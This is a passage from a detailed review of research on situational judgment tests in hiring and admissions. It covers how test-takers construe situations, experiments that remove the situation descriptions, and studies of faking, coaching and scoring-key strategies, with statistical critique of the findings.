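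Nine experts supplied the scoring key. In this item, (D) earns three points, (B) and (C) earn two, and (A) and (E) earn one. Wang and colleagues call the total "situation evaluation". They expected cooperative people to attend more to cues that call for cooperation, so the score would add to what the response ratings show about the trait.

The cue people chose predicted how cooperative their responses were, with correlations of .31 among 136 master's students and .39 among 154 employees. It also explained about an additional 3 percent of the variance in task performance, as rated by superiors or team leaders, and about an additional 5 percent of the variance in interpersonal performance, as rated by teammates. A third study with 266 students gave similar results whether people chose the cue before or after rating the responses, which makes it less likely that the first question simply influenced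 answers to the second.

The scoring makes it hard to tell whether the test measures personality or knowledge. Wang and colleagues treat the choice of a cue as partly an expression of personality. But people earn points for agreeing with experts about what matters, which is also how an ordinary SJT measures knowledge. In the sample item, the possible meeting (E) is the cue most obviously connected with cooperation, but it earns the fewest points, so a person who chose it because they like working with others would get the lowest score.

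Wang and colleagues also asked people which quality each item was meant to measure, with cooperativeness as one of several options. Those who could tell gave more cooperative responses. This ability did not improve predictions of task performance once the researchers controlled for experience, personality and cognitive ability, but it still helped somewhat in predicting interpersonal performance.

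### Construal without right answers

Freudenstein, Schäpers and colleagues (2020), in *Is it all in the eye of the beholder?*, measured construal using ratings that have no correct answers. Across three studies, 1,239 participants answered SJT items and rated each situation on eight dimensions known as the DIAMONDS: duty, intellect, adversity, mating, positivity, negativity, deception and sociality. A high rating for deception, for instance, means that the person thinks somebody in the scene is being deceived.

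The first study used 23 items from three tests. People's ratings of the situations helped to predict their answers, even after Freudenstein and colleagues allowed for each person's general habit of seeing situations as unpleasant, for example. The dimensions that predicted answers differed from item to item, and the researchers could not find a general rule for which dimensions would predict answers to which items. In the second study, how people saw the situation still predicted their answers to most items when they were shown only the response options, so people evidently infer a situation from the options too.

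Someone who has just chosen to confront a colleague may then describe the scene as more hostile to justify the choice. In the third study, people finished all the items before rating any situation, which made the ratings less likely to influence the answers. But the answers could still have influenced the ratings. Construal predicted answers to 15 of the 18 items in that study. It explained only about 5 percent of the variance on items about personal initiative, compared with 38 percent on items about self-consciousness. The figure for self-consciousness may be higher because saying you would feel embarrassed in a situation is close to describing it as unpleasant.

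Freudenstein and colleagues also report that, for 14 of the 18 items, construal predicted at least one peer-rated outcome beyond what the answer itself predicted. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because they tested eight dimensions against four outcomes for each item, giving 32 chances of a significant result. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant result for 14 or 15 of the items. The average gain in explained variance was between 6 and 10 percent, but eight random predictors would explain about 6.5 percent in a sample of 125. About 50 of the 576 coefficients were significant, compared with about 29 expected by chance, so the effect may be real but small. The studies by Rockstuhl and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues are better evidence that construal predicts performance, because each added a single score.

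### Two accounts of the same answer

Interactionists, who explain behavior by the combination of person and situation, take these results as support. They think personality affects how people interpret a situation, and that this interpretation guides their response. On the knowledge account, the beliefs behind the answers apply across many situations, and people taking an ordinary SJT neither report how they interpret each situation nor get credit for interpreting it well.

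The equation for implicit trait policies makes the disagreement more exact. Let $C$ be how strongly a person thinks that the situation calls for a trait, with 0 as the average. The rating of option $j$ then becomes

$$R_j = a + (w + b\,C)\,T_j + e_j$$

where $w$ is still the person's general policy and $b$ is how much the reading of the scene changes it. If Anna's $w$ and $b$ are both 1, she gives kindness a weight of 2 when she sees an overwhelmed colleague ($C = 1$) and none when she sees an exploitative one ($C = -1$). The knowledge account implies that $b$ is small on ordinary tests, and the interactionist account that it is large. None of the three construal studies estimated $b$, because none measured people's general policies as well as their readings.

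The 2020 results show that people's readings of a situation are related to their answers on many items, which the knowledge account has to accommodate. But the results offer little support for the first step in the interactionist explanation, that personality shapes the reading. If personality shapes the reading and the reading shapes the answer, the reading should account for part of the link between the trait and the answer. Freudenstein and colleagues found this for only two of the 18 items, both about self-consciousness. They suggest that the relationship between personality and people's readings may not be linear, but their study did not test this.

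The knowledge account can also explain some of the evidence for construal, because understanding why a colleague has gone quiet is arguably part of knowing how to deal with people. In the studies by Rockstuhl and colleagues, skill at judging the people in the videos correlated .30 and .28 with cognitive ability but only .16 and .10 with agreeableness. Judging people *accurately*, at least, seems to depend more on cognitive ability than on agreeableness.

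## What happens when the situation descriptions are removed

If people answer an SJT item by working out what its situation calls for, they should not know which option to choose without the description. Without its description, the late-report item still has four options: quietly do the colleague's part, meet the colleague to offer help and agree a new date, say that it is the colleague's problem, or report the colleague to the manager. Most readers would probably still pick the meeting, and they could also guess from the options that a colleague has fallen behind with something.

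Krumm, Lievens and colleagues (2015) turned this idea into an experiment in *How "situational" is judgment in situational judgment tests?* They randomly assigned people to take a test either with its situation descriptions or with the response options alone, and scored both groups with the same key. Random assignment should have made the two groups about the same in personality, ability and knowledge, so a clear difference in scores would have to come from the descriptions.

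### A teamwork test without its situations

In the first study, 436 students and working adults took the Teamwork-KSA Test, a commercial SJT with 35 items and four options per item. One item describes an argument among co-workers over who should do an unpleasant routine task. The credited answer is a rotating schedule. The other options are to let the supervisor decide, to let the earliest arrivals choose, and to assign the task permanently to one person chosen at random. People who saw only the options knew the test was about teamwork, and the credited option mentions sharing a "chore", so they could work out roughly what the argument was about.

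The description made no statistically significant difference for 25 of the 35 items (71 percent) after Krumm and colleagues corrected for multiple testing. With 35 comparisons, one or two would look significant by chance alone, so the correction requires much stronger evidence for each item. Without the correction, 16 items (46 percent) showed no significant difference. People did better with the description on another 16 items and better without the description on the remaining three.

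The results were similar for students and working adults, and whether the instructions asked what people should do or what they would do. Removing a long description did no more harm than removing a short one. The content of the options seemed to matter more. Two teamwork experts who did not know the results judged whether each item's options described general rules of action or rules specific to the context, and removing the description did much more harm where they judged the rules to be specific.

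### Pilots, and people thinking aloud

The second study used 552 pilots with an average of 16 years' flying experience. They answered ten items from each of three tests, covering pilot judgment, teamwork and integrity. Krumm and his co-authors expected removing the situation descriptions to lower scores most on the pilot judgment items, since it is hard to say how to land a plane without knowing the weather or the length of the runway.

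The description made no significant difference on 43 percent of the 30 items without the correction and 63 percent with it. For pilot judgment alone, the figures were 30 and 60 percent. Without the correction, seven of the ten pilot items showed a difference, compared with five of ten on each of the other tests. This does not amount to a trend in favor of the prediction, because the description helped on only four of those seven items, and the pilots did better without it on the other three.

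The pilot test may also have been a poor choice for showing that job-specific knowledge needs a context. When 190 people who had never flown took the ten items, they averaged 5.3 correct answers, not far below the pilots' 6.1. Some of the options also reveal much of the situation. In one item, a plane's alternator fails at night. Three of the four options include switching off most of the electrical systems, and three give the distance to a different airport.

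In the third study, 40 people each answered about half of the teamwork items without the situation descriptions while thinking aloud. Assistants then sorted 665 statements by the kind of reasoning in them. When people gave a general reason for an option, such as that it was practical, fair, motivating or good for the team, they chose the right answer 60 percent of the time, against 36 percent when they gave no such reason. Comparing the options with one another did not reliably help.

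Krumm and colleagues conclude that high scorers relied on general rules about what works, but their analysis compares answers, not people, so it does not show that high scorers reasoned differently from low scorers. Someone may also choose on a hunch and find a general reason afterwards. Nobody thought aloud with the descriptions in view, so people may reason differently on the complete test.

### No significant difference is not no difference

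The effect looks smaller in the total scores than in the item counts. On the 35-item test, people averaged 20.64 with descriptions and 17.67 without. That is a drop of about three points, or .80 standard deviations, which psychologists would call large. The pilots' total over 30 items also fell by about three points, from 19.68 to 16.52, or 1.11 standard deviations.

The drop in the totals is consistent with the many "unaffected" items because a single item is a very noisy measure. With about 220 people in each group and the corrected threshold, the first study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of roughly .37 standard deviations in an item's scores. On an item that half of the people get right, that is a gap of 18 percentage points. The study would have missed a gap of ten points about four times in five.

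Small differences also add up across a test. If $k$ items each differ by $d$ standard deviations and correlate $r$ with one another, the totals differ by approximately

$$d_{\text{total}} = \frac{d\,\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1 + (k-1)\,r}}$$

The average item difference in the first study was only .18. The test's reliability of about .50 implies that its items correlated about .03 with one another. With 35 items, the formula gives a total difference of .75, close to the .80 in the actual scores. To show that an item works equally well without its description, a researcher needs evidence that any difference is too small to matter, which takes a much larger sample than failing to find a difference.

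Krumm and his co-authors also tested whether items were harder overall without descriptions, and the result narrowly missed significance (*p* = .075). But the test treated the 35 items with descriptions and the same 35 without them as 70 unrelated items. Some teamwork items are much harder than others, and that variation made the effect harder to detect. Comparing the two versions of each item, using the effect sizes in the article, gives a *t* of about 3.8, which would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

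Random guessing would give an average score of 8.75 on the 35-item test, so scores should not be near zero even without the situation descriptions. People who saw the complete items scored 11.9 points above guessing, and people who saw only the response options scored 8.9 points above it. The options alone were therefore enough for about three quarters of the gain over guessing.

That is still a remarkable result for a test that is supposed to simulate situations at work. It shows that people don't need the description to give a sensible answer. But "71 percent of items" is a poor summary, because the figure depends heavily on the sample size and the threshold. A study with 50 people per group would have found even more "unaffected" items.

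### Personality and ability without the situation

In *The role of situations in situational judgment tests*, Schäpers, Mussel and colleagues (2019) predicted that test-takers without a situation description would rely on their personality and reasoning ability instead, so both should correlate more strongly with the scores.

Researchers tested the effect of removing the situation descriptions on 1,092 members of an online research panel, who took a test of personal initiative and a teamwork test, and on another 578 people, mostly students, who took the Team Role Test. Removing the descriptions lowered scores by .18 standard deviations on the initiative test, .54 on the teamwork test and .88 on the Team Role Test. The Team Role Test has the longest and most detailed descriptions of the three, which may be why its scores fell most. On that test, people who saw only the response options beat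 guessing by only about 60 percent as much as people who also saw the descriptions.

The correlations with ability and personality did not rise as predicted. These are some of them:

| Test and attribute | With descriptions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative test, cognitive ability | .04 | .13 |
| Teamwork test, cognitive ability | .29 | .24 |
| Team Role Test, verbal ability | .25 | .26 |
| Team Role Test, conscientiousness | .12 | .12 |
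| Team Role Test, agreeableness | .13 | .00 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and Schäpers and colleagues conclude that personality and ability matter equally with and without descriptions. The evidence for ability is fairly convincing, at least against a large change, but the evidence for personality is weaker. Only about 100 people per group in the online study had personality scores, and in groups of that size two correlations could easily differ by nearly .30 by chance. The Team Role study was larger, but its correlations with personality were so low that it could easily have missed the loss of one. Its correlation with agreeableness fell from .13 to .00, which could be either chance or a real change.

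In the online study, Schäpers and his co-authors also tested whether the options give the situation away. They gave a third group options reworded to remove references to the missing description. For example, an option about correcting "some of the errors" from a new computer program became one about correcting errors in general. Average scores fell only a little further, from 0.29 to −0.22 on the initiative test (where bad choices lose a point) and from 4.21 to 4.00 on the teamwork test. So leftover clues helped somewhat, but they do not explain most of how well people did without descriptions.

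Applicants also did not seem to mind very much, despite Crook's concern that they would reject tests with less detail. People found the teamwork test somewhat less relevant to teamwork and less enjoyable without the descriptions. For the initiative test, removing the descriptions made no reliable difference to any of the six opinions the study measured.

### Predicting broad and narrow outcomes

A test can become harder without becoming less useful. If every applicant scores three points lower, their ranking and the correlation between scores and job performance stay the same. The shortened test's validity is therefore a separate question from its difficulty, and it interests employers more.

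Krumm and his co-authors could say little about it because they checked the pilots' scores only against flying experience, and the correlations were low in both versions (.02 to .19). The Team Role study had better data, because colleagues rated 304 participants and supervisors rated 108. Two of the outcomes were broad (doing one's assigned work well and helping colleagues beyond what the job requires), and two were closer to the test's content (adaptability in dealing with people and confidence in working in a team).

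| Outcome and rater | With descriptions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned work, colleagues | .20 | .12 |
| Assigned work, supervisors | .20 | .09 |
| Helping, colleagues | .09 | .06 |
| Helping, supervisors | .06 | .18 |
| Adaptability, colleagues | .20 | −.05 |
| Adaptability, supervisors | .34 | .11 |
| Confidence in teamwork, colleagues | .19 | .01 |
| Confidence in teamwork, supervisors | .15 | −.25 |

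Removing the descriptions made no significant difference to how well the test predicted the broad outcomes. It predicted the narrow outcomes less well without them, and the drop was significant for colleagues' ratings of adaptability and supervisors' ratings of confidence in teamwork. Schäpers and colleagues suggest that details about particular situations improve prediction mainly when the outcome resembles those situations.

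This is plausible but far from settled. The study included 12 such comparisons, four of them with self-ratings, and if they were independent, chance alone would produce two or more significant ones about 12 percent of the time. But all four correlations with narrow outcomes in the table fell, from an average of .22 to −.04, while the average for broad outcomes fell only from .14 to .11.

The encouraging results for broad outcomes also need caution. With about 50 supervisor ratings per group, the difference would usually not be significant even if removing the descriptions cut the test's validity from .20 to zero. Descriptions are a large part of the cost of developing an SJT, but an employer could not safely conclude from these data that they are a waste of money.

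### Filmed situations

Situations may matter more when people can watch them, because a film shows faces and conveys tone of voice, which a written description leaves out. Schäpers, Lievens and colleagues (2019), in *Removing situation descriptions from situational judgment test items*, tested this with the 17 leadership scenes that Oostrom and her colleagues had used. They randomly assigned 279 people with some leadership experience to versions with filmed, written or no descriptions, and with filmed or written options.

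Removing the descriptions lowered scores by about .53 standard deviations in both the all-video and the all-text version. Each of these groups had only about 46 people, so the true effect could be considerably larger in one format than in the other. But the results don't support the idea that films make the test more situational.

The study also illustrates the problem with counting how many items show a significant difference. After correction for multiple testing, the description made no significant difference for 15 of the 17 items (88 percent) in either format, even though the total score clearly fell. With groups this small, the study could reliably detect only single-item differences of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more.

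To find out how much the options reveal, Schäpers and colleagues showed eight raters each item's options and a set of statements about the missing scene, half of which were true. The raters judged between 53 and 91 percent of the statements correctly, depending on the item, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. Some items' options therefore reveal most of the scene, and others almost nothing. But people answering without descriptions did not do better on the items whose scenes were easier to reconstruct. With 17 items and eight raters, this result can rule out only a strong connection. Still, it suggests that people often recognize a good response without first working out what happened.

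### Tests built to measure traits

Schaepers and colleagues gave each person one half of the test of five narrow traits with situation descriptions and a matched half without them. Removing the descriptions hardly changed the average correlation with self-ratings (.45 with them, .46 without), and the average correlation with acquaintances' ratings was higher without them (.29, compared with .21). Descriptions should matter most in tests like this one, which use them as cues for a particular trait.

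The largest change was on the self-discipline items, whose correlation with self-ratings rose from .34 to .53 when the descriptions were removed. Trait activation theory would predict the opposite. In the item about an unfinished presentation, someone who reads only the options still sees a choice between doing the work promptly and watching television first. With no particular evening to imagine, people may describe what they are usually like, as they do on a questionnaire.

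The sample was only large enough to detect differences of about .20 between correlations, so smaller losses remain possible. The two halves also did not rank people identically, and nobody yet knows what the descriptions add. Even so, this is the clearest case of an SJT keeping its relation to personality without situation descriptions.

### Whether people just pick what sounds good

If people can answer without the description, they must be using something in the options. They may choose whichever option sounds most desirable. For example, "meet the colleague, offer help and agree a new date" sounds more reasonable than "say that it is the colleague's problem".

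Kaminski, Felfe and colleagues (2019) found in *A closer look at response options* that the desirability and plausibility of the options together explained about a third of the reliable variance in people's answers to a situational judgment test. Most of the consistent differences in answers therefore had some other source.

The influence of desirability is also hard to interpret. People may favor a desirable option to make a good impression, but they may also consider it desirable because such actions usually work. Offering help, for example, is admirable and, in most teams, effective. Unless a test includes options that sound good but fail, or the reverse, the influence of desirability will be hard to distinguish from that of general knowledge.

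The German Research Foundation (DFG) funded several of these experiments, and its summary of the whole project, *Taking the Situation in Situational Judgment Tests Seriously*, gives desirability a smaller role. When the researchers examined the parts of items separately, desirability had a significant effect on only a few items. This need not contradict Kaminski and her co-authors, since modest effects on many items can again be hard to detect one item at a time.

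According to the DFG project summary, answers based on the options alone best predicted answers to the full item. However, when the researchers wrote items to include trait-relevant information and then removed it, the test's dependence on context changed. The researchers conclude that answers are "not very 'situational'" and probably depend mostly on the options, and on trait-relevant information where an item includes it.

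### Disposition, knowledge or ability

The experiments are most informative about the role of ability. Removing the descriptions did not clearly change how strongly SJT scores correlate with ability. The correlation should have risen if people used general reasoning to reconstruct the missing situations, and fallen if long descriptions had made the SJT a reading test. The descriptions are therefore probably not the main reason for the correlation. Ability may still help people compare the options, or may have helped them learn what works years before the test.

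For the knowledge account, the results suggest that a large part of what SJTs measure is general domain knowledge. People have learned that sharing an unpleasant task fairly usually works better than leaving it to one person, and they can apply this without a situation description. Lievens and Motowidlo based their 2016 proposal partly on such findings. But the drop in total scores shows that people also use the details of a situation when they have them. Effective behavior includes knowing when a usually good action is wrong, which a test without situations can hardly measure.

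The trait account can explain the same results, because people also bring their dispositions to every situation. If Anna sees only the four options from the late-report item, she may pick the meeting because she is agreeable, or because experience has taught her that such meetings tend to succeed. Removing the description changes neither her agreeableness nor her experience, so she would give the same answer on either account.

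Changing the description would reveal more than removing it. Suppose the item said that the colleague had already missed three agreed deadlines and that the client would cancel if the report was late again. Offering help and a fourth deadline would now be a bad response. If Anna's answers reflect knowledge, she should abandon that option about as readily as an equally knowledgeable disagreeable person. If they reflect her disposition, she should be slower to abandon it.

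## Faking, coaching and the wish to look good

Anna's answers reveal her disposition or her knowledge only if she answers candidly. Applicants for a job or a place at medical school have a reason to choose whatever earns the most points. They can fake, for example by saying they would talk to the colleague who is late when they know they would avoid the conversation. They can learn how the scoring works, perhaps from a paid course. Or they can rely on their sense of what other people approve of, which most of them have had since childhood.

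In *What if applicants fake their responses?*, Seitz and colleagues (2025) use "faking" to mean deliberate distortion aimed at other people, and they separate it from self-deception. A manager who sincerely but wrongly believes that he handles conflict well will describe himself too favorably, but he is not faking or being dishonest.

### Why "would do" leaves more to fake than "should do"

Under a knowledge instruction, applicants who want to impress and applicants who are being honest will both name the response they believe is best. If they are wrong about what works, wanting to look good won't help them find the right answer. Under a behavioral tendency instruction, the two groups may answer differently, because people often know of a better response than the one they would really make.

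A small model shows what this does to the score. Let $K$ be the score a person would get by naming the responses they consider best, and $B$ the score they would get by candidly describing their own behavior. If $f$ is the extent to which they replace the candid answers with the impressive ones, their score on a "would do" test is

$$S = (1-f)\,B + f\,K$$

Suppose $B$ is 12 and $K$ is 20. A candid person ($f = 0$) scores 12, someone who fakes half the answers scores 16, and someone who fakes them all scores 20. For the person who fakes them all, the "would do" test has become a "should do" test, because every answer comes from knowledge.

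Faking can change who gets the job because it raises some people's scores more than others'. An anxious person who knows exactly what to do can gain a lot from it, while someone who already acts on what they know gains nothing. People also differ in how willing they are to fake.

Applicants can fake their answers even to "should do" questions. An applicant may privately think that reporting the colleague works best, but choose a meeting because they guess that the experts prefer it. That applicant misreports a belief instead of a behavior.

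### Experiments on deliberate faking

Nguyen and colleagues had their 203 students, who answered every item under both instructions, take the SJT and a Big Five questionnaire twice, once honestly and once as if they were applying for a job in customer service. About half of them answered honestly first. These were the average SJT scores:

| Question and order | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
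| Would do, honest then faking | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| Would do, faking then honest | 14.1 | 13.0 |
| Should do, honest then faking | 20.7 | 18.9 |
| Should do, faking then honest | 21.0 | 18.5 |

On the "would do" questions, people scored higher when faking than when answering honestly, by .34 standard deviations if they answered honestly first and by .15 if they faked first. On the "should do" questions, they scored higher on the first attempt, whether or not they were faking. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that everyone gave their best answers the first time and then, when asked to answer differently, changed some of them for the worse.

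Scores from first attempts alone suggest that even the "would do" questions were hard to fake for people who hadn't seen them before. People who faked first averaged 14.1, and people who answered honestly first averaged 14.4. The honest-first group also did somewhat better on a test of cognitive ability, but that difference could hide a faking effect of only about a tenth of a standard deviation. On the personality questionnaire, the same comparison shows clear faking, of about .4 standard deviations for conscientiousness and .65 for emotional stability.

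People who faked on their second attempt raised their scores from 14.4 to 16.7, about a third of the way to the 20.7 they had scored by naming the best responses. In the model, their $f$ was about .36. But they had just marked the best response to each item, and may have assumed that the next question called for a different answer. Real applicants who see only the "would do" question could raise their scores more.

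Peeters and Lievens (2005), in *Situational judgment tests and their predictiveness of college students' success*, found a much larger effect. They randomly divided about 290 Belgian psychology students into two groups and gave both a "would do" test about student life. One group answered honestly, while the other chose the answers that would make the best impression in a college admission exam.

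| | Honest | Faking |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 11.30 | 15.05 |
| Standard deviation | 4.27 | 3.37 |
| Correlation with grades | .33 | .09 |
| Correlation with conscientiousness | .48 | .18 |
| Correlation with agreeableness | .26 | .04 |
| Correlation with reasoning ability | .06 | −.05 |

Peeters and Lievens put the difference in average scores at .89 standard deviations. Just over half of the students had faked, but if a college had admitted only the top quarter of scorers, 76 percent of those admitted would have been fakers.

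Faking also removed most of the relation between the scores and personality, and the scores almost stopped predicting grades. Their correlation with reasoning ability stayed close to zero, though it might have risen if faking had turned the test into a good test of knowledge. Perhaps nearly all the students could see which answers looked good. The fakers' scores were less spread out and less reliable, with a coefficient alpha of .48 compared with .62. Together, the smaller spread and lower reliability imply that the reliable variance fell by about half.

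Peeters and Lievens describe their experiment as a worst case. They cite a meta-analysis by Edens and Arthur in which instructions to fake raised scores by .73 standard deviations, but real-life motives raised them by only .30. The correlation of .09 is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −.07 to .25. Some tests seem much harder to fake, such as a multimedia SJT about resolving conflicts that Peeters and Lievens mention, on which people who tried to fake did no better than people who answered honestly.

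SJTs seem harder to fake than personality questionnaires. *Sweet little lies* (Kasten, Freund and Staufenbiel, 2020) compared an SJT for conscientiousness with an ordinary questionnaire for the same trait, and in both laboratory studies people distorted the questionnaire more. In the first, 137 people took both measures honestly and then dishonestly. Only cognitive ability explained how much they faked on the SJT, but personality also mattered on the questionnaire. This makes sense if faking an SJT means working out which response is best, whereas the best answer to a questionnaire statement like "I keep my promises" is obvious.

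### What real applicants do

Laboratory experiments show how much people can fake, which may be more than real applicants do. The best evidence about applicants comes from *The Effects of Response Instructions on Situational Judgment Test Performance and Validity*, a 2009 experiment in which Lievens, Sackett and Buyse randomly assigned medical college candidates to the two versions of one test.

They found no meaningful difference in average scores, although their sample of 2,184 was large enough to detect a gap of little more than a tenth of a standard deviation. When nothing is at stake, people usually score higher on "should do" questions. Students in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment scored about six points higher, roughly one standard deviation.

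The simplest explanation is that $f$ was close to 1 among the candidates, so those asked what they would do mostly named the response they thought best. But the "should do" scores still correlated more highly with cognitive ability than the "would do" scores, which would not happen if the two versions had become identical. Some candidates may still have described themselves, or chosen what sounded good without considering whether it would work.

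The two versions also had the same criterion-related validity, which is reassuring after the steep drop that Peeters and Lievens found. The model predicts this result because if pressure turns a "would do" test into a "should do" test, the two should predict performance about equally well. Employers would still learn less about applicants' dispositions than they hoped.

A later study, *Effects of response instructions on situational judgment test performance*, compared 946 medical residents who took an SJT for their own development with 275 applicants to residency programs. Applicants scored higher, as one would expect if they tried harder or faked more. Scores were also lower under the "would do" instruction once the researchers had allowed for the setting, which fits less well with the 2009 result. However, this gap is an average over both settings, so it could still mostly close when the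 stakes are high. The residents and applicants were also different people.

### Exploiting the scoring key

Some ways of gaining points require neither lying nor knowing more about the job. Suppose Hana takes the late-report item from the beginning of this report and knows only that (b), meeting the colleague, is good and that the other three options are poor. If she rates (b) 7 and the rest 1, her total distance from the experts' averages of 3.5, 6.5, 1.5 and 2.5 is

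$$2.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 5.0$$

If she rates (b) 6 and the rest 2, it is

$$1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3.0$$

Her score is now as good as Ben's, though she has learned nothing about colleagues or reports. The trick works because experts disagree a little, so their average rating is rarely at either end of the scale.

Cullen, Sackett and Lievens (2006), in *Threats to the operational use of situational judgment tests*, used a video to teach undergraduates strategies for two SJTs intended for college admissions. On one of them, the College Student Questionnaire, avoiding extreme ratings alone could raise a trainee's score by more than a standard deviation. But on average, according to a later article by Sackett, Lievens and a colleague, trained students scored only .24 standard deviations higher than untrained ones on this test, and .22 lower on the other, the Situational Judgment Inventory.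 A strategy that works with one scoring method may be useless or harmful with another.

Developers can prevent this trick by scoring people on the correlation between their ratings and the experts'. Hana's two sets of ratings have the same shape, so they would get the same score.

The scoring method also affects whether researchers notice faking. In *Faking on a situational judgment test in a medical school selection setting*, De Leng, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2019) tested the same 317 applicants twice, first when little depended on the result and then when it affected their selection. The applicants gave more extreme ratings the second time, but their scores rose only under scoring methods that control for rating tendencies like this. With distance scoring, applicants can choose better responses but lose the extra points by rating them too extremely.

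### Coaching for an admission exam

The best studies of coaching outside the laboratory concern Belgium's medical and dental entrance exam, which candidates who fail in July can retake in August. In *The effects of coaching on situational judgment tests in high-stakes selection*, Lievens, Buyse and colleagues (2012) estimated that coaching raised SJT scores by about half a standard deviation, enough to move a candidate from the 50th percentile to about the 69th.

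The main difficulty is that candidates choose whether to pay for coaching. In *The use of Situational Judgment Tests in Admission to Higher Education*, a dissertation on the same exam, Buyse (2011) studied 894 people who failed in July and took the SJT again in August. Of these, 218 paid for coaching in between, and they had done worse in July than the others. Buyse therefore adjusted for July scores and compared coached and uncoached people who were similarly likely to seek coaching, using propensity scores that estimate this likelihood from a person's background.

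The estimated gain was .50 standard deviations for the SJT, .45 for the science knowledge tests and .34 for the cognitive ability test. So the SJT was not unusually easy to coach. People willing to pay for a course may also have worked harder in general, which would raise all three scores, and background information may not capture this difference.

Stemig, Sackett and Lievens (2015), in *Effects of Organizationally Endorsed Coaching on Performance and Validity*, studied 1,085 people taking the exam for the first time. Test-takers had to identify the best response on the SJT, so coaching can help even when there is little to fake.

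| Type of preparation | Share who used it | Difference in SJT score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Free information session at a university | 41% | .51 |
| Exercises in the free official brochure | 69% | .39 |
| Paid online coaching | 18% | .16 |
| Paid private tutor | 8% | −.19 |

The free methods were associated with the largest advantages, and controlling for school performance and parents' education reduced these only slightly. Private tutoring may have been poor, or it may have attracted people who would have done even worse without it. Stemig and colleagues also suggest that people who have already failed once are more attentive to coaching, which could explain why paid coaching appeared to help the August candidates more.

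Free coaching doesn't make the exam equally fair to everyone, because candidates with better school records and more educated parents were more likely to attend the information sessions.

### Whether coaching harms validity

Stemig and colleagues use the psychologist Samuel Messick's 1981 distinction between three effects of coaching. Coaching may raise scores without improving the underlying attribute, which makes the test less valid. It may remove a handicap, such as not knowing what an SJT is, which makes the test more valid. Or it may improve the attribute itself, in which case the higher scores are deserved and validity need not change. A short course cannot change personality or intelligence much, but it could correct an implicit trait policy, for example by teaching a candidate that patients respond better to a doctor who listens than to one who takes charge.

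Among 154 candidates who went on to medical school, SJT scores correlated .169 with grades in courses on communication and other interpersonal skills. Controlling for coaching lowered the correlation to .153. If coaching had mainly added undeserved points, controlling for it should have raised the correlation. This supports Stemig and colleagues' conclusion that coaching did not harm validity, though the sample is small.

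Even coaching that teaches nothing useful would do little damage to the overall correlation. Suppose a share $p$ of candidates gain $d$ standard deviations that they don't deserve, and that coaching is unrelated to both ability and later performance. The validity then becomes

$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{1 + p(1-p)\,d^2}}$$

If a quarter of candidates gain half a standard deviation, a validity of .200 falls to about .196. But the unfairness to individuals can be much greater than this small drop suggests, because half a standard deviation is easily enough to move someone past the pass mark.

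It is less clear whether coaching teaches anything useful. Stemig and colleagues report that it mostly did not carry over to interpersonal grades, because only the brochure exercises had a statistically significant relation to them. They suspect that this is because conscientious students both read brochures and get good grades. But students who had attended information sessions got grades .34 standard deviations higher, other things being equal, with a standard error of .18. This estimate is compatible with both no benefit and a substantial one.

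### Working out what the test is looking for

An applicant without a coach can still try to guess what an item measures. Psychologists call this skill the ability to identify criteria. People who are better at it tend to do better in assessment centers and interviews, so one might expect them to do better on SJTs too.

*Does understanding what a test measures make a difference?* (Reznik, Krumm and colleagues, 2024) found little sign that people answer SJTs by guessing what they measure. When 391 people answered 55 items from five SJTs, their ability to work out what a test measures, called the ability to identify criteria, had only a small effect on their answers. Another 491 people took a complete teamwork test, and this ability had a small correlation with their scores when the instructions described low stakes and none when they described high stakes. If people used their guesses to impress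 an employer, the correlation should have been stronger with high stakes.

In the studies by Wang and colleagues, recognizing the trait was associated with more cooperative responses, but their whole test was about cooperativeness, so the trait was a good guide to the answer. On most SJTs it is a poor one, because someone may realize that the late-report item is about teamwork and still not know whether a good teammate would quietly do the colleague's part.

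Telling people the scoring criteria may help them more than trying to guess the criteria does. Buyse describes an experiment in which a ten-minute explanation of the scoring dimensions raised SJT scores by .34 standard deviations. Reznik and colleagues suggest that whether people identify a criterion may depend more on the item than on the person. If almost everyone recognizes some criteria and almost nobody recognizes others, skill at guessing cannot explain much of the difference between high and low scorers.

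### When knowing what looks good is the point

Lievens and Motowidlo remark that general domain knowledge resembles social desirability. Parents and teachers teach children that considerate behavior works and, at the same time, that people approve of it. An applicant who chooses the considerate response because people approve of it may therefore be using the knowledge the test is meant to measure.

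Whether this counts as faking depends on the purpose of the test. If an employer wants to know whether applicants recognize effective behavior, those who recognize it have earned their points, even if they would sometimes behave differently. If the employer wants to know how applicants usually behave, the same answer is misleading.

People can also approve of actions that are not effective. An applicant who rated actions by how admirable they sound would overrate quietly doing the late colleague's part, as Anna did. General domain knowledge has to be correct, so it includes knowing what people admire only where the admired action also works.

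The evidence for this idea is mixed. Kasten and her colleagues found that cognitive ability explained faking on an SJT, which suggests that looking good took some thought. In the 2009 experiment, the "would do" test was as valid as the "should do" test, even though applicants had good reason to give the answers they thought were right. But when Peeters and Lievens asked students to make a good impression, the students' scores hardly predicted their grades.

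These results can be reconciled if the knowledge is real but predicts nothing because nearly everyone has it. In a sample item from Peeters and Lievens, the test taker is overwhelmed by assignments. The credited answer is to set priorities and work through the tasks systematically, and another option is to take a day off with friends. Few students who want to impress a college would choose the day off. A test made up of such items can detect differences in what students admit to doing, but not in what they know they should do. Items with a less obvious impressive answer would reveal more differences in knowledge.

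Employers also cannot simply subtract the wish to look good from people's scores. *Approval motivation and situational judgment tests* (2011) tested a model in which the desire for approval is linked to SJT scores through its association with agreeableness. Peeters and Lievens cite several researchers who argue that social desirability questionnaires partly measure real differences in personality, and that controlling for them reduces validity. For example, someone who reports always being considerate may be faking or unusually considerate.

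## Whether these tests measure one thing or are only a method

What an SJT score reflects depends on the instructions, the scoring key and the stakes for the test taker. One possible explanation is that the SJT, like the interview, is only a method of asking questions. An interview can assess a candidate's knowledge of tax law, calmness under pressure or interest in the job, so it makes little sense to ask what interviews in general measure.

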